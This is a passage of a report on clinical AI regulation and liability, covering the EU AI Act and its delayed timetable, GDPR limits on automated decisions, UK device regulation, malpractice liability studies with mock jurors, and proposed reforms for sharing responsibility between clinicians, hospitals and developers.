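Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

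### What the AI Act leaves undefined

The Act doesn't specify a qualification, a test, a number of training hours or a minimum time per case for overseers. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but nobody has to measure how often they follow wrong advice. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still scored lower when given flawed advice.

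It is unclear who should oversee the tool. The doctor at the bedside can examine a patient and dismiss a false sepsis alarm, but she can't see that the alarm has become less accurate across the hospital. Noticing that takes someone who tracks every alarm, such as a manager, who can't judge the patient. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for both abilities, so a hospital will probably need to divide oversight between doctors and managers and give someone the authority to switch the tool off.

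The Act doesn't specify when clinicians should override a tool or whether they should consult a second clinician. For remote facial recognition, EU lawmakers generally require two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring this for every diagnosis would be expensive, but lawmakers could have required it for the most dangerous decisions.

Technical standards and official guidelines may fill some of these gaps. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission must now write guidelines on Article 26, and these could clarify what competence and support mean in practice for hospitals.

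### The new timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of the duties for high-risk medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as deciding who gets public benefits.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace AI Act duties |
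| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the separately listed uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices, including the duties of hospitals that use them |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Emergency triage is one of the separately listed uses, but triage software can also be a medical device. The Omnibus requires software that is both to follow the device assessment procedure, but does not specify which starting date applies. Its manufacturer should probably plan for December 2027.

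Tools already on sale get a longer exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Hospitals that use the model are exempt too. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. The exemption ends in 2030 for public authorities, though the Omnibus doesn't say whether a public hospital counts as one.

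### What didn't change for medical devices

MedTech Europe (2026), a device industry association, wanted lawmakers not only to delay the AI requirements but to put them into device law, so that companies would have a single route to market. The European Parliament proposed a version of this, but the final agreement made the change only for machinery.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the digital industry's association, estimates that the exemption for machinery will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It also objects that medical device companies still face overlapping obligations. But the overlap may be smaller than this suggests. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from the association of notified bodies, says that these bodies already expect to check both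 sets of rules in one procedure. Team-NB also points out that developers would have had to meet the same requirements if lawmakers had moved them into device law. It is more worried that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, which could delay assessments just before the 2028 deadline.

To remove duplication, the European Union added a power for the Commission to limit particular duties where device law gives equal or better protection, provided this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to limit the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers. Article 14 should still be hard to limit, because device law deals with errors in using a product but has no specific rule on automation bias.

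The duty on AI literacy has become weaker. From February 2025, companies and hospitals had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a good course, even if some doctors learned little from it. From 2028, however, the people it assigns to oversee a high-risk tool must have the necessary competence and training.

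### Can an AI decide alone?

Data-protection law restricts a hospital's use of selective delegation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data. The hospital then needs the patient's explicit consent, or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case it must protect the patient's rights and interests.

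In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, the AI settled 700 cases without a clinician. If that meant sending 600 patients home without treatment, the hospital would probably need consent or a specific law. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this requirement because a radiologist read every mammogram. Device law is less of an obstacle. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification for software that, without a radiologist, reports on chest X-rays showing no abnormalities.

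A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a doctor is involved. European data-protection authorities say that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that token involvement doesn't count. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital where doctors almost always followed a risk score, but credit and medicine differ enough that this isn't certain.

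Patients can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company with an opaque model may struggle to provide that explanation. But most patients can't rely on this right, because a doctor normally makes the final decision.

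### Telling patients, and the French rule

The AI Act does little to fill this gap. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation of the system's role, but both rules cover only the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Patients therefore have these rights when software triages them in an emergency department, but usually not when it analyses their scans.

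France has gone further with a 2021 bioethics law. A health professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning from large datasets must make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told what the result means. This applies to prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Professionals must also know when such a device is in use and have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced.

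The same law requires designers to ensure that users can understand how the algorithm works. It doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or whether it must cover each result. A general account of the data and method might satisfy the law, even though a doctor couldn't use it to tell whether a particular diagnosis was wrong. If courts required an accurate explanation of each result, companies might have to withdraw some opaque tools from France.

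The French rule also applies only to medical devices. A radiologist who uses certified software to look for a fracture has to make sure the patient knows it is being used, but the rule may not require the same of a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about that patient, even though nobody has assessed the chatbot for medical use.

### Device regulation in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on directives the EU has since replaced. But it also accepts devices that have passed EU assessment.

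The British regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11. The maker of the emergency LLM could plausibly argue that a list of possibilities is not a direct diagnosis, which would leave the tool in Class I. The maker could then declare that the tool complies and register it without outside assessment. The same tool would probably be in Class IIb in the EU.

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a report in the health technology publication HTN, says an independent commission found that makers of many AI devices take this route, so regulators know little about the tools' risks and benefits. The commission thinks some of these tools may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

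HTN also reports MHRA guidance on *ambient voice technology*, software that listens to consultations. Under the guidance, this software isn't regulated as a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes (standard labels for conditions and treatments) for a clinician to review. Some products that do more are devices, so a transcription tool that began suggesting diagnoses could need regulation even if its maker called the change a minor update.

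### Airlock trials and the national commission

Since 2024, the MHRA has run AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox*, which is a supervised setting where companies and regulators work through the problems of regulating particular AI devices. Taking part doesn't authorise a company to sell its product. The first group included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a Newton's Tree system that monitors other AI tools for changes in performance. The law firm Gowling WLG reports in *AI In Healthcare* (2026) that the MHRA opened applications for a third phase in October 2026, with themes drawn from the commission's recommendations.

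The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on device rules and wider questions such as accountability and clinical practice. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers in the Kenyan clinic trial. The commission (2026) gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

The commission's most novel proposal is *staged authorisation*, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals that showed they were ready would use a new model under close supervision, with extra safeguards. The company would collect evidence from this use before applying for full authorisation. The proposal resembles the FDA's idea of supervising AI somewhat like a trainee doctor, and it poses the same risk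 to the first patients whose care involves the tool.

Much would depend on the supervising hospitals. Jennifer Dixon, head of the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

The commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, a public way to look up safety problems, and fines for companies that break the rules. It recommends change control plans like those in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Contracts would set out which safeguards the company and the hospital must each provide, partly so that front-line staff aren't responsible for all of them. Hospitals would have to train staff to use the tools.

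Patients told the commission that they want to know when AI is part of their care, and the commission recommends telling them in a proportionate way. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants' top priority was accuracy, and they wanted human oversight as a condition of using AI. The commission will have to reconcile accuracy with oversight when a clinician's involvement makes the AI's answer less accurate.

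On 6 October the UK government published the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations but did not immediately change the law. The MHRA has chosen ten priorities for the next year, including modernising device rules, strengthening monitoring and training staff. Gowling WLG reports that the government has committed to new legislation as well as guidance. Until that legislation passes, a company can still declare a tool in a low risk class compliant and sell it.

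### Data protection and NHS guidance

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general limits on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR, but kept strict conditions for significant decisions based on health data. These conditions apply when no human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. A British hospital that let an AI discharge patients without human involvement would therefore face much the same restrictions as a French one.

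NHS England also requires makers of health software to meet one safety standard, DCB0129, and organisations that use the software to meet another, DCB0160. Both standards predate LLMs but apply to many AI tools. NHS Resolution, which runs the indemnity schemes for NHS organisations in England, has published guidance on how those schemes apply when hospitals use AI.

Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a log of the ways the software could harm patients. For the sepsis alarm, the log might include the danger that nurses wait for an alarm before checking a patient who looks ill. The hospital would estimate how likely and how serious this danger is, then record its response, such as keeping routine checks at fixed times. Such a measure is more specific than asking staff to remain aware of automation bias, and the hospital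 can check whether nurses still follow it.

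## Who is responsible when a decision made with AI harms a patient?

When a decision made with AI harms a patient, the clinician and the hospital are usually held legally responsible, even if the AI's advice was wrong. Patients have found it harder to sue the companies that make the software. Suing these companies will become easier in the European Union for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

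### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A bad result alone does not prove a breach. The doctor's care must have fallen below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources.

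Courts learn what the standard of care is from expert witnesses. In the United States, each side hires its own, and a jury often decides between them. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the case. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and their view is logically defensible.

### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

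*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to doctors who use AI. In its example, a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and an AI recommends either the usual dose or an unusual one. The advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it, which gives eight cases. In each case, only one of the two doses would help the patient.

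| | AI recommended the usual dose | AI recommended an unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No harm | No harm |
| Right advice, rejected | Harm from an unusual dose: probably liable | Harm from the usual dose: probably not liable |
| Wrong advice, followed | Harm from the usual dose: probably not liable | Harm from an unusual dose: probably liable |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No harm | No harm |

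A doctor is probably liable only if she gave an unusual dose and it harmed the patient, regardless of what the AI recommended. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway.

Legal protection for doctors who give the usual treatment could be bad for patients. Suppose an AI recommends unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the AI harms 20 patients, and all 20 may have a good case against her. If she always rejects its advice, she harms 80 patients but is unlikely to be held liable, because they all got the usual treatment.

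The rule also has a benefit, because usual care is often based on trials and long experience, while an AI's unusual recommendation may be based on neither.

### If using AI became usual practice

The standard of care changes as doctors change what they do. If competent doctors routinely followed a particular tool, a doctor who gave an unusual dose on its advice could defend herself by citing that practice. A patient harmed by the usual dose could also argue that a competent doctor would have followed the tool's advice.

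Using an AI tool would probably become a defence before failing to use one became a ground for suing. Many US courts accept a practice that a respectable minority of doctors follow, so early users of a tool could gain protection before most of their colleagues had adopted it. The same rule would later protect doctors who kept to the older practice. The timing would vary by specialty and depend partly on guidelines from professional bodies.

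Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU. The surgeons did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

Even then, a doctor could not simply obey the tool. If it recommended a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, a competent doctor would still be expected to notice the problem. The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned in 2019 that fear of lawsuits could lead doctors to defer to AI too much. Doctors might then lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

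### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

No court appears to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent in following or rejecting a medical AI's advice. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used the chemotherapy example. They surveyed 2,060 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the usual dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

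*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. A higher rating in the table means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

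| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, followed | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All four groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose. That fits the legal analysis, since she gave unusual care. But under that analysis, a doctor who rejects an unusual dose should also be safer from liability than one who accepts it. Participants in 2020 instead rated the doctor who accepted the unusual dose as slightly more reasonable, and the later groups' ratings showed no clear difference.

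In the 2020 ratings, following the AI raised a doctor's average score by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for giving the usual dose. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage doctors to accept even unusual AI advice.

The study's design calls for some caution because every patient came to harm, so the AI had been right whenever the doctor rejected its advice. Participants may have been reacting to that hindsight rather than to the rejection itself. A real jury would have the same hindsight, though, because patients rarely sue unless they are harmed.

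The penalty for rejecting the usual dose also fell from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The effect was in the same direction both times, but its size may depend on how people feel about AI at the time. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them.

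### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

When a radiologist overlooks a tumour, a court must decide whether she looked carefully enough, not whether she chose an unusual treatment. If an AI found the tumour, that can make it seem that she was careless.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 people in a study published in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

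| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and how often it misses things | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. For the sepsis alarm described earlier, it is 4 in 886. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as infallible until somebody tells them how often it fails. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the tool's error rates, including how many of its positive findings are false alarms.

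Radiologists could protect themselves by ordering more tests whenever the AI flags something, but many patients would then have tests they did not need. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's marks permanently with the images. Radiologists there are under more pressure to order extra tests, because a patient's lawyer could find an ignored flag years later.

The order of work also affects whether jurors hold the radiologist liable. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The share who held the radiologist liable was 75% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice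 and AI*.

The second radiologist missed the bleed twice but apparently came across as more careful. A hospital might adopt this workflow to reduce its legal risk, even if the workflow slowed diagnosis without making it more accurate.

### When the hospital or the developer is liable

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented them to patients as its own staff.

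Hospitals can also be negligent themselves. Most US courts expect them to check a doctor's competence before letting her practise, and a court might extend that duty to AI tools. A hospital that bought a sepsis model without asking for any evidence, or ignored reports that it was missing cases, could then be found negligent. Courts may hesitate to go further. In a 1996 case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court left open how far hospitals must investigate the devices they use. It worried that hospitals might spend a lot repeating the FDA's work without making patients much safer.

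Patients can sue a developer for negligence or under *product liability*. In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but generally not that the company was careless. The defect may be in the design, in how the company made that particular item, or in missing warnings. If a company trained a cancer model mostly on white patients and did not warn hospitals, a Black patient who received the wrong dose as a result might have a claim over the design, the warning or both.

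So far, most US courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor's final say, which is meant to protect patients, therefore also helps protect the software's maker from liability.

Federal law can protect the company too. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, the FDA's strictest form of approval has blocked many claims under state law, but most AI devices reached the market through a less demanding route that gives much less protection.

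Developers and hospitals can also shift liability between themselves by contract. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Medical Economics that physicians and hospitals currently bear the liability. A hospital with enough bargaining power can insist that the developer pay for harm caused by the tool. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, has accepted liability for its system and insured itself against claims.

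### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help someone harmed by an opaque model. The company also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

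A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer alone does not prove a defect. The sepsis alarm misses one case in five. If its maker told hospitals this, a single missed patient would be weak evidence of a defect. A much higher miss rate in a group of patients the maker never mentioned would be stronger evidence.

The Directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, but not a doctor's negligence. If a defective tool and a careless doctor both contributed to the injury, the company can't use the doctor's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or her hospital under national law.

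A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients sue people and organisations at fault, including those that use AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law.

In Great Britain, product liability rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is unclear whether that Act covers software supplied without a physical product.

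### Is it fair to blame the clinician?

A person can be legally liable for harm without being morally to blame for it, and vice versa. Philosophers commonly hold that a person deserves blame for harm only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, about the risk.

Suppose the tool from an earlier example, which is 95% accurate overall but right about only 60% of transplant recipients, raises no alarm for a man with a transplanted kidney. His doctor sends him home, and he dies of an infection. The developer had the test results for transplant recipients but published only the overall figure, and the hospital never asked for more. The doctor didn't know about the weakness and could not have changed the software, yet the man's family will probably sue her or her hospital first.

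Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a *liability sink*. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from the rest of a machine, the clinician draws liability away from the people who designed, sold and bought the tool. They warn that companies create liability sinks when they add a clinician as a final checkpoint without giving her any real control. In their simulated consultations, the clinicians and the actors playing patients all expected the clinician to be liable, whatever happened.

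The usual argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they choose when to rely on a tool. Similarly, doctors don't control how companies make drugs, but they are still responsible for prescribing them sensibly. Surgeons in the focus groups generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible even when they used AI.

The reply works if the doctor had a real choice. If the man looked seriously ill and she sent him home because the software gave no warning, she deserves some of the blame. If he had no symptoms that would have worried a careful doctor, and the hospital had told her the tool was reliable, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Her choice is also less free when the hospital requires her to use the tool, when she has two minutes to decide, or when she expects a jury to punish her for ignoring it.

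Someone can still be responsible for harm even if nobody can explain how the AI reached its answer. Mishra distinguishes several meanings of accountability, including being responsible for an outcome, behaving ethically and compensating people for harm, and argues that none of them requires an explanation of the model's reasoning. In the transplant case, the developer is to blame for hiding the test results and the hospital for not asking about them, and we can tell this without knowing how the software calculated its answer.

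### Sharing the cost

One remedy is to divide liability according to what each party did. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI's output led to harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In the transplant case, a court might make the developer pay 60%, the hospital 30% and the doctor 10%, but those shares are hard to work out. The patient's family should not have to wait for that, so a court could let them collect the full amount from any liable party, which the others would then reimburse for their shares.

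Who pays for injuries also affects which tools hospitals buy. Suppose mistakes injure 60 patients a year, and the hospital compensates half of them while doctors' insurers compensate the rest. A new law then makes the hospital compensate all of them if it uses AI. If the AI reduces injuries to 40, fewer patients are harmed, but the hospital pays for 40 injuries instead of 30. The hospital therefore has a financial reason to refuse the tool unless it prevents at least half of the injuries.

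### Compensation without proving fault

Under a *no-fault* scheme, a fund compensates injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. New Zealand does this for injuries caused by medical treatment, and the United States has a similar fund for people harmed by certain vaccines. A fund for AI could pay patients sooner and spare doctors much of the fear of being sued.

Somebody would still have to decide whether the AI caused the harm. Many patients with sepsis die despite good treatment, so if the AI misses a case, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm would have saved the patient. A flat charge on every use of AI would also give a careless developer no reason to improve. The fund could charge more to developers whose tools harmed more patients, but hospitals would have to report those injuries reliably.

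### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects clinicians from liability if they meet certain conditions, such as using a tested tool on suitable patients after proper training. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes hospital protocols that would protect clinicians who override flawed AI advice.

A hospital can promise to pay a doctor's legal costs or not to discipline her, but only legislation could stop a patient from suing. When she has to decide, the doctor doesn't know for certain whether the AI's advice is flawed, so a fairer condition for a safe harbour would be that she had a good reason at the time for following or rejecting it. If the law protected only doctors who followed the advice, they would have even more reason to defer to it. A safe harbour would also leave the injured patient without compensation unless the developer or a fund paid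 instead.

### Judging the doctor and the AI as a pair

Aiersilan's main proposal is to treat the doctor and the AI as a single entity responsible for a diagnosis. The doctor would have access to the patient's original data as well as the AI's conclusions. Before acting, she would have to justify agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, and insurers would pay her for the time this took.

A court could judge the quality of care by asking what a competent doctor using the same tool would have done, instead of comparing the doctor with one working alone. This standard has some appeal because it would suit cases in which the doctor's mistake and the AI's were hard to separate.

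Aiersilan's proposal is less useful for deciding who pays. A doctor and an AI tool have no joint funds or insurance, and Aiersilan does not say how to divide the damages between the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Aiersilan also wants the doctor to have the final say on what the AI's output means. A court could easily take that as a reason to hold her responsible for the pair's mistakes, which would make her a liability sink again.

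## Where do theory, guidelines and law conflict, and what reforms are proposed?

Philosophers, professional bodies and lawmakers all want evidence that an AI tool is accurate for the patients it will serve, and a hospital can often meet several of their demands with the same tests. These demands conflict mainly over the clinician's role. Many rules depend on the clinician checking the tool's advice, but she may lack the time or check badly, and on some questions the tool does better without her.

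### One sepsis alarm, several sets of demands

The sepsis alarm from the earlier example catches 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis among 1,000 and raises 98 false alarms.

| Source of the demand | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Evidence that the alarm is accurate enough for patients like these |
| Professional guidelines | A test on the hospital's own patients, trained staff, a way to override the alarm, and regular checks |
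| US device law | FDA review before sale, because the alarm is time-critical |
| EU law | Outside assessment before sale and, from August 2028, a competent overseer |
| Negligence law | The response a competent doctor would have made |

A silent test on current patients would largely meet these demands. It would give a reliabilist the right kind of evidence, follow the guidelines, and give an EU overseer figures for judging the alarm.

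These demands are harder to reconcile for bedside alarms. US device law assumes that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind an alarm, while guidelines and EU law rely on people being able to override it. A doctor can still examine the patient and override the alarm, but she can't be expected to judge the model as well.

Local testing can also reveal a fault that the hospital cannot fix. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, report that developers often switch off a model's ability to learn when they release it, to avoid a new FDA review. A European hospital that substantially modified the alarm itself could take on a manufacturer's duties. The hospital's only options may be to change the threshold, if the company allows it, or to switch the alarm off.

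The law may also be applied differently from how it is written. Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model as decision-support software exempt from FDA review before sale, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's guidance. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed the alarm it uses.

### Time to check against time to treat

If clinicians examine flagged patients before treating them, they can avoid giving unnecessary antibiotics to the 98 who were falsely flagged. But examining all 114 flagged patients at ten minutes each takes 19 hours of clinicians' time, and sepsis can become fatal while a patient waits for a doctor.

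The conflict is less serious when the check takes ten minutes and a doctor is free. In the Johns Hopkins study, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours did better. The danger is greater at night, when one doctor may cover several wards. At those times, a hospital could let the alert automatically trigger a nurse's visit and a blood test, and require a doctor's judgment only for the antibiotics.

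Aiersilan's requirement that doctors justify their response to the AI is meant to slow them down. This "cognitive friction" might catch some wrong advice, but requiring it for each of 114 alarms would mostly produce hurried notes. It makes more sense before a dangerous or irreversible step. Fixed protocols may also help with speed. In an ongoing study of hospitals, Raz and colleagues found that teams with well-defined routines were more likely to integrate AI into their work, for example by letting it detect strokes on scans and alert staff.

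### Explanations against false reassurance

Patients seem to value explanations, but not enough to accept more mistakes. In one study that Hekler and Buettner cite, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an AI that nobody could explain, even if it was over 98% accurate. But when participants in a UK citizens' jury study had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system, 86–92% preferred accuracy in healthcare.

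Explanations can show clinicians that a model's reasoning is faulty, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. Hekler and Buettner describe a review of ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. More trust helps patients only when the advice is right, so developers should measure whether an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject more right advice.

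Raz and colleagues think clinicians currently care more about accuracy than explanations, but could demand explanations as liability rules develop, because these provide a record they can use to defend a decision. That would be a poor reason to add explanations, since one can look good in court even if it misled the doctor at the time.

Raz and colleagues also suggest telling patients about the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and perhaps letting them choose. This could work for a planned cancer treatment, but not for a sepsis alarm, which runs on every patient in the ward, including some who are too ill to discuss it.

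### A human final say against accuracy

Clinicians with an LLM have often done no better than the LLM alone. Where that is true, requiring a clinician's approval takes time without improving accuracy, and may reduce it.

But AI has outperformed clinicians mostly on test cases, and a clinician at the bedside may have information the model lacks. A clinician's mistakes also affect only her own patients, while a faulty software update can affect every hospital that installs it at once. Hekler and Buettner report that many patients prefer a human to decide even when they accept that the AI is better at diagnosis.

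These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that a legal duty of oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because someone is supervising them. He proposed that agencies be required to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. His cases came from government, but the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice suggest that the problem is similar in medicine. Lawton and colleagues, who object to "liability sinks", add that the overseer may also take the blame.

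The line between assisting and deciding can be rather artificial too. Raz and colleagues say some imaging tools are allowed to highlight suspicious pixels on a scan but not to circle them, because a circle would count as interpretation. They also criticise restricting ChestLink, Oxipit's autonomous software, to normal chest X-rays. They think it could have learned from all cases under clinicians' supervision, which would have shown how much benefit the restriction prevents.

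### Exempting tools that clinicians can check

The US exemption for software whose advice clinicians can check is sensible for a simple drug-interaction alert, because the company can correct its table of interactions quickly and a long regulatory review would add little.

The exemption is harder to defend for an LLM that suggests treatments. To qualify under the law, the software must enable the doctor to check its advice, but no one has to show that doctors do check it or that checking catches mistakes. The dermatology physicians could read the cited passages, yet they still sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

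Ending the exemption alone would not solve this. Hekler and Buettner report that about 96.7% of AI devices in the United States reached the market because they were substantially equivalent to existing products. In one analysis of 521 authorised devices, 144 had been validated retrospectively and 148 prospectively, leaving more than 200 in neither group. A better condition for the exemption might be a small experiment in which typical users have to spot the tool's mistakes.

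### Testing the clinician and tool together

Before approving a tool, regulators could require the kind of team test that Li and colleagues recommend to hospitals, perhaps at the FDA's proposed "clinical confirmation" stage. Companies would report separately how often clinicians accepted correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice.

Researchers have little incentive to study how physicians and AI work together. Hekler and Buettner argue that universities and journals reward these slower studies less than papers showing that "AI outperforms physicians."

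Cost is a serious objection to testing clinicians and tools as a team. Researchers need about 96 decisions in which the tool's advice was wrong to estimate, within ten percentage points, how often clinicians resist wrong advice. If the tool is wrong once in ten cases, that takes about 960 cases, and more if each clinician contributes many of them. Researchers can plant errors to reduce the number, but clinicians may become more suspicious of a tool that is often wrong. The results could also become outdated when the company updates the model. A regulator could reasonably require full team testing only for tools whose mistakes could seriously harm patients, and ask for a shorter repeat test after major updates.

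### Who checks the tool after the sale, and who pays?

Rules for makers of AI tools mostly apply before a sale, but many problems appear afterwards. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate in validation studies but had problems in clinics with poor images and unreliable internet, according to Hekler and Buettner. Raz and colleagues find that hospitals often have to invent their own quality checks, with doctors acting as the "AI's QA testers" and working out where the AI raises too many alerts.

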